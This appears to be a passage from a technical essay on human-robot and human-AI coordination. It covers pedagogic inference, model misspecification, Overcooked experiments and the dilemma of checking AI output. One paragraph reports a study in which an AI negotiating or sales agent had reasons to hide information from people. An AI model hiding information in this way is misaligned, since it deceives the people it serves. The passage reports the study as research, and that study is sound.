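1. Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. Literal robot, pedagogic person
3. Literal robot, literal person
4. Pedagogic robot, literal person

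The proof compares each pair with the next. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second does at least as well as the third because a person who teaches a literal robot does so to improve the result. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The ranking holds even if people aren't fully rational, as long as teaching a literal robot doesn't lead to a worse result than acting literally.

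The theorem implies that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as the opposite mistake. The pedagogic robot can still be the better choice. In the grass example, it has the higher average payoff whenever more than a third of people teach.

The human data support the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles of three colours were each either safe or cost 2 points, giving eight possible sets of rules. In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other condition, people were told that someone else would learn from their moves and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. These people more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

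Each robot then guessed the rules from the recorded moves. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model of them.

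Part of the gap arises because people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. This is a concern for designs such as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot, which relies on people choosing their actions to communicate.

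### How errors in the human model spread

A human model can predict people's behaviour better without improving the robot's inferences about what they want. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixed model that fitted the teachers' moves much better than either original model, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate.

They also built a small example in which a better model of behaviour leads to worse inferences. The example has two possible goals and three actions. In nine observations, people with goal 1 chose action A twice and action B once, while people with goal 2 chose B twice and action C four times. Both models describe goal 1 correctly. For goal 2, the first model gives B its true frequency of 1/3, while the second gives it 2/3.

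The first model predicts the actions better. But a robot that uses it and sees action B can't tell the goals apart, because B has a probability of 1/3 under each. A robot with the second model leans towards goal 2, which is right in two cases out of three. The probability it gives to the correct goals, multiplied over the three cases, is 4/27, or about 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first. (The paper prints the second model's figure with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.)

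The example works because the robot also starts with the wrong belief that the goals are equally likely, although six of the nine observations come from people with goal 2. The error in the second model happens to offset this mistake. With the correct starting belief, the accurate model does better, by 0.148 to 0.128. Improving one part of a model can therefore make the inferred goal worse if another part is still wrong, so a designer should test the inferred goals directly wherever the true ones are known.

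More general results are mixed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny worst-case error in the human model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and conclude that very mild errors in the standard models can lead to very large errors in the reward.

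The cursor game has both kinds of error. Suppose the person accounts for only 90% of a copying machine's reaction, but the designer assumes they account for all of it. If the designer has the correct best-response line and repeats the earlier calculation, the inferred favourite is still m = 0.7, but the inferred penalty for missing it is about 14% too small. That error would hardly matter to a machine designed only to minimise the person's cost, but it would bias one that weighs the person's cost against its own.

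A small measurement error distorts the estimated cost much more when the machine barely varies its policy. If m moves by L units for each unit that the cursor moves, the designer finds the slope of the cost in m by dividing the slope in h by −L. With L = 1, misjudging the cursor's resting place by 0.01 changes the estimated slope by about 0.007. With L = 0.05, the same error changes it by about 0.2, when the true slope is only about −0.25. Rules with a larger L give much better information, but a driver may not tolerate a steering controller that experiments with them at speed. The designer may have to run those trials in a simulator and then check whether the driver wants the same things on the road.

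## Testing the design with people

A game model predicts how people will behave with a machine that nobody has used yet, so the designer must eventually compare its predictions with how real people behave. It is cheaper to start with simulated people and then replace the designer's assumptions with real behaviour one at a time.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
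| Simulated partners | Programming errors, instability, dependence on one type of partner | How real people behave | Scores with partners outside the training set |
| People with a prescribed cost | Whether people plan and react as the model predicts | What people want | Prediction error on new controllers, distance from the predicted outcome, the person's cost |
| People with their own goals | Whether the machine helps with what people want | Changes that take weeks | Effort, workload, use of the override, whether people choose the system again |
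| Long use | Learning, fatigue, reliance, lapses in checking | Very rare failures | The same measures over time, performance without the machine, share of planted errors caught |

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI systems in general, using simulated participants for quick iteration and real ones for systems close to release. Most of the experiments described so far, including the cursor game and the robot arm with two targets, belong in the second row because the experimenters told people what to aim for.

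### What a game model has to beat

A game model is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than both having no human model and using a fixed prediction of what the person will do. The comparison has to use a controller that was not involved in fitting the models.

In the cursor game, suppose the designer has watched people while the machine held m = 0 and must then predict where they will put the cursor when the machine copies them. People settle near +0.2. With no human model, the natural guess is the centre of the screen, which is off by 0.2. The fixed prediction, which assumes people stay at their old position of −0.133, is off by 0.333. The Nash equilibrium of −0.2 is off by 0.4, so a game model with the wrong assumption about what the person anticipates does worse than no model. Only the human-led Stackelberg model beats both baselines.

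The distance from the predicted outcome also needs a margin of error. If people's average positions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a test with 20 people gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.047 on each side. That is easily narrow enough to distinguish the Nash position at −0.2 from +0.2, but not from the machine-led Stackelberg position at −0.16.

The same baselines apply to performance. The designer can build a controller with each model and compare people's outcomes. Testing the person alone and the machine alone is also useful. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In one task, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so comparing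 the pair only with unaided people would have made the combination look successful.

### Why simulated partners mislead

A simulated person who minimises the cost function in the designer's model will reach the equilibrium that the designer calculated, so the simulation checks the software but doesn't test whether the model describes real people.

Simulated people also tend to be too helpful. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models*, note that experiments with language systems often rely on fully cooperative simulated users, such as ones instructed to answer every question truthfully. Such a user would never exaggerate a preference or lean on a robot arm, so the test leaves out the behaviour most likely to break an agreement.

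Language models that simulate people can behave more freely, but they may react to the wrong things. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 conversations between an AI agent and a simulated person with conversations between similar agents and 290 real people. In some, a job candidate negotiated with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had a reason to hide something. The researchers varied the simulated person's personality and the AI's behaviour, including whether it sometimes showed its reasoning.

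In the simulated negotiations, personality had the strongest effects. With real people, the AI's behaviour mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. In a scenario with an AI sales agent, showing the reasoning lowered a language model's scores for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit in the simulations but raised them with real people. The people themselves rated the AI as less truthful when it showed its reasoning, so the results depended on who gave the ratings as well as on whether the AI negotiated with simulated or real people.

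The finding about personality is less certain, because only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, one of the two traits in the study. The method also gives no significance tests for individual effects. Even so, a designer who relied on the simulations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about showing the AI's reasoning in the sales scenario.

Longer tasks may widen the gap between simulated and real teams. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), simulated team members communicated less as the scenario became more complex, which left them fewer chances to align their goals. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends using simulated teams to prepare more focused studies with real users, and this seems the right role for simulation.

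### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported a well-known failure of simulated partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens posed different problems. One was so cramped that the cooks easily collided, and in another neither cook could serve a soup alone.

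Developers had already used *self-play*, in which a program trains with copies of itself, to build programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this would work less well when the players share a payoff. In a competitive game, a program benefits from the other player's mistakes. In one of their examples, it plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 because its opponent chooses badly. In the cooperative version, the program aims for a joint payoff of 8, but its partner makes the wrong choice and both get 1.

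They compared three kinds of agent. The first trained in self-play, and the second trained in a population of three agents that played with each other. The third trained with a model of human players, though in most kitchens it started with self-play. To build that model, they recorded about 16 two-person games in each kitchen and applied behaviour cloning to half of the recordings. They used the other half to build a separate simulated human for testing.

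The first two agents scored far lower with the simulated human than with agents like themselves, and they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, for 400 time steps per kitchen. Each person played with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens, and in the remaining two it scored about as well as the better of the other two agents. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

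The differences were smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agent kept to one direction and collided with people until they gave way. The simulated human couldn't learn to give way, so the simulation overstated the harm to the score. In the tests with people, the score alone didn't show that they were doing all the adapting.

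Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 of a possible 300 games because the recording was faulty or the person wasn't trying to cook. Many of these people seemed to be testing the agent, such as by getting in its way. In an analysis of all the data, the advantage over the population agent remained significant, but the advantage over self-play did not (p = .06). Excluding those games is reasonable in a test of coordination towards a prescribed goal, but some people had evidently chosen a different goal, and users of a real product will too.

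### Training partners for new people

Carroll and colleagues also raised the possibility that the human model had helped simply by exposing the agent to more varied situations. If so, self-play across many kitchens might do nearly as well. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that agents trained this way worked well with new human partners.

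Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. They trained six agents in self-play on randomly generated kitchens and kept an early, a middle and a late version of each to represent different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with all of these versions, again in many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate the partner's move to some extent.

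Seventy-three people tested the new agent and five others. Each person played in one of two kitchens, with one 200-step game for each agent, in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than all five others, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

More varied training partners are probably not the whole explanation. One of the losing methods, CoMeDi, trains partners to differ from one another. In a test with 25 people in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), it was the only one of four agents to outscore an expert human partner. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently each method's training partners acted in the same situations. CoMeDi's partners averaged 0.43 and those of Zhang and colleagues averaged 0.30, yet the Zhang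 agent did better with people.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also argue that partner diversity is insufficient, especially when a team must complete many steps in sequence before earning any reward. During training, they give their agent extra reward for moving the team towards patterns of play that have scored well. They tested it in two studies, one in which ten people played with it one-to-one and another in which 20 people played in pairs, with one machine partner per pair. Each study compared the agent with two rival methods in three kitchens. Four of the 12 comparisons were significant, all in the new agent's favour.

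Two of those four came from one-to-one games in a kitchen with a long chain of steps. People averaged 251 points with the new agent and 217 and 174 with its two rivals. The published p-value for the weaker rival is the smallest the test can give with ten people, so all ten must have scored higher with the new agent than with that rival.

The same kitchen allows an unusually direct comparison of simulated partners with people. The new agent's advantage over the stronger rival was 15.9% with people, 16.5% with trained game-playing partners, and 106.8% with GPT-5-mini, a language model instructed to act out different personalities. The agents ranked in the same order in all three tests, but the advantage measured with GPT-5-mini was more than six times the advantage measured with people.

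Another approach is to give simulated partners human limits. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses a game in which one player fires a spacecraft's main engine and the other fires its side thrusters. The simulated partners react after a delay of roughly 140–190 milliseconds and miss small changes in speed and angle.

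These limits made the simulated players more realistic, but not realistic enough, when compared with 20 people who played the game alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited players 1.62 times and the unlimited players 6.12 times. Across 22 features of play, the limited players still differed from people about three and a half times as much as two random halves of the human group differed from each other. They also corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

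An agent trained with the limited partners did about as well as two standard methods when paired with other kinds of simulated partner. It is unknown whether the agent does better with people. Simmons and colleagues have scheduled a study with 100 participants and point out that researchers rarely check whether rankings from simulated partners hold for people.

### People with their own goals

In all these kitchens, the experimenters decided what counted as success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of what can go wrong when they don't. A player who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. An agent that has trained only with score-seeking partners adds onions, making a mixed soup worth nothing. A model that adds noise to score-seeking behaviour won't capture the player's preference, because the preference isn't a mistake.

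Once people choose their own goals, the designer can no longer calculate their cost and has to rely on several imperfect measures. Force sensors record physical effort. Questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index measure how demanding a task feels. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used this index alongside questions on trust and satisfaction. Designers can also count how often people override the machine, but this is informative only if overriding is easy.

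The most useful single question is whether people would choose the system again, and offering a real choice is a better test than asking for a rating. For example, participants could end a session by picking the controller for one more round, with working alone as an option. A high score doesn't show that people would choose the system again, since people in Sheng and Paleja's study still trusted machine teammates less than human ones.

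### What a short test misses

People usually improve with practice, so whichever controller they use last has an advantage. Randomising the order spreads this advantage evenly across the controllers, and repeating the first controller at the end shows how large it is. Fatigue has the opposite effect, putting the last controller at a disadvantage. A tired person contributes less, but so does someone who has come to rely on the machine. A rest can help distinguish the two, because it should increase only the tired person's contribution.

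The designer can detect reliance by removing the machine's help for short periods and comparing people's performance with their unassisted performance at the start. Hafs and colleagues alternated two minutes of assistance with one minute without it. Repeating this pattern over several weeks would show whether patients were gaining or losing strength.

Few studies in this field last long enough. In *CooT* (2025), for instance, participants played one game with each of seven partners in each of three kitchens. Short tests also miss rare failures. If a system fails on average once in 500 uses, a test of 100 uses has an 82% chance of producing no failures.

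People are likely to check a machine's answers less as it gets better. Suppose that checking an answer takes the user 1 minute and always finds an error, and that a missed error wastes 20 minutes. Checking saves time only while the machine is wrong more than 5% of the time. At 2%, the user does best to stop. If an update later raises the error rate to 10%, a user who no longer checks loses an average of 2 minutes per answer and may not notice. The designer can test for this by planting known errors and recording how many of them people catch.

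### When everyone delegates

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends the problem of checking AI output from one user to a population. Users choose among five strategies, which range from accepting a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for themselves to accepting the AI's output by default. In between, they can check each output before using it, develop an answer jointly with the AI, or vary their effort with the stakes.

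This part of the model treats the AI's reliability as a fact about the world that users discover gradually, and doesn't treat the AI as a player. After each use, users may change strategy depending on how competent the AI seems, which errors they notice and how much work checking takes. Hila expects users who care most about output to settle into accepting answers by default, because the answers are fluent and mostly good, and the errors are easy to miss. More cautious users keep checking when the stakes are high.

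Between users, the choice of whether to check becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Hila assumes the order of the payoffs without giving numbers, but it could arise between two colleagues who depend on each other's work. Suppose checking subtracts 2 from the checker's payoff and adds 1.5 to each colleague's payoff, including the checker's. If both check, each gains 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one checks, that person loses 0.5 and the other gains 1.5. Each is therefore better off not checking, whatever the other does.

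For a whole population, Hila writes the value of delegating as

U = P(n)/C + r n

where n is the level of delegation, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from working the same way as others. Quality falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. (Hila's text also allows quality to rise at first.)

To see how a population can get stuck, let n be the share of people who delegate, and let P/C be 4 − 2n. If r = 0, careful work is worth 2.5, and delegation spreads until n = 0.75, where delegating is worth the same. If r = 1 for both groups, delegating is worth 4 − n and careful work 3.5 − n, so delegating is better at every n and everybody ends up doing it. Each person then gets 3 and can't gain by switching back alone, although everyone would get 3.5 if they all worked carefully.

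The result depends on the assumption that one person's unchecked errors harm others. If the person who checked received the whole benefit of 3, both colleagues would check. They would also both check if the effort of checking counted as a loss of 1 instead of 2, because each would then gain by checking regardless of what the other did. Hila recommends open discussion of norms within groups, and institutional rules such as audits and records of where results came from.

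All of these conclusions, including the loss of skill, the lock-in and the proposed remedies, are theoretical. Hila reports no data on how often people check or on any population that has become stuck. The closest observed evidence partly conflicts with the theory. In the task where the AI was right 73% of the time and the human-AI pair 69%, people would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Their problem was poor judgement about when to trust the AI, not too much delegation. But accuracy on a single task doesn't measure how years of use affect people's skills.

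### Signs of failure

Some failures appear in recordings of the interaction before they affect average scores. The same sign can have different causes, so the causes below are the first ones a designer should investigate.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep pushing after the movement has stopped | Each is pulling towards its own target, as at a Nash equilibrium | Agree on one target and show it to the person, or soften the machine's correction |
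| Oscillation | The machine reacts too fast for the person's delay, or the model leaves out the arm | Slow the machine's reactions, and add the delay and the arm to the model |
| The person goes passive | The machine does more whenever the person does less, or the person is tired | Add the machine's own effort to its cost, and test again after a rest |
| A good fit fails under a new controller | The model describes a fixed rule, or a flexible noise or habit term hides a wrong assumption | Fit several controllers together, and reconsider what the person anticipates |
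| The person always gives way | Training has left the machine with one rigid convention | Train with more varied partners and environments, including models of real people |
| Both sides wait or repeat the same moves | The machine has a wrong model of its partner, or neither side gains by acting alone | Add a rule for breaking deadlocks, or let one side act without the other |
| Scores improve but people prefer to work alone | The measured cost leaves out something people care about | Measure effort and workload, and vary the machine's policy to find the missing terms |
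| People miss planted errors | Checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth | Make checking cheaper, and schedule regular practice without the machine |
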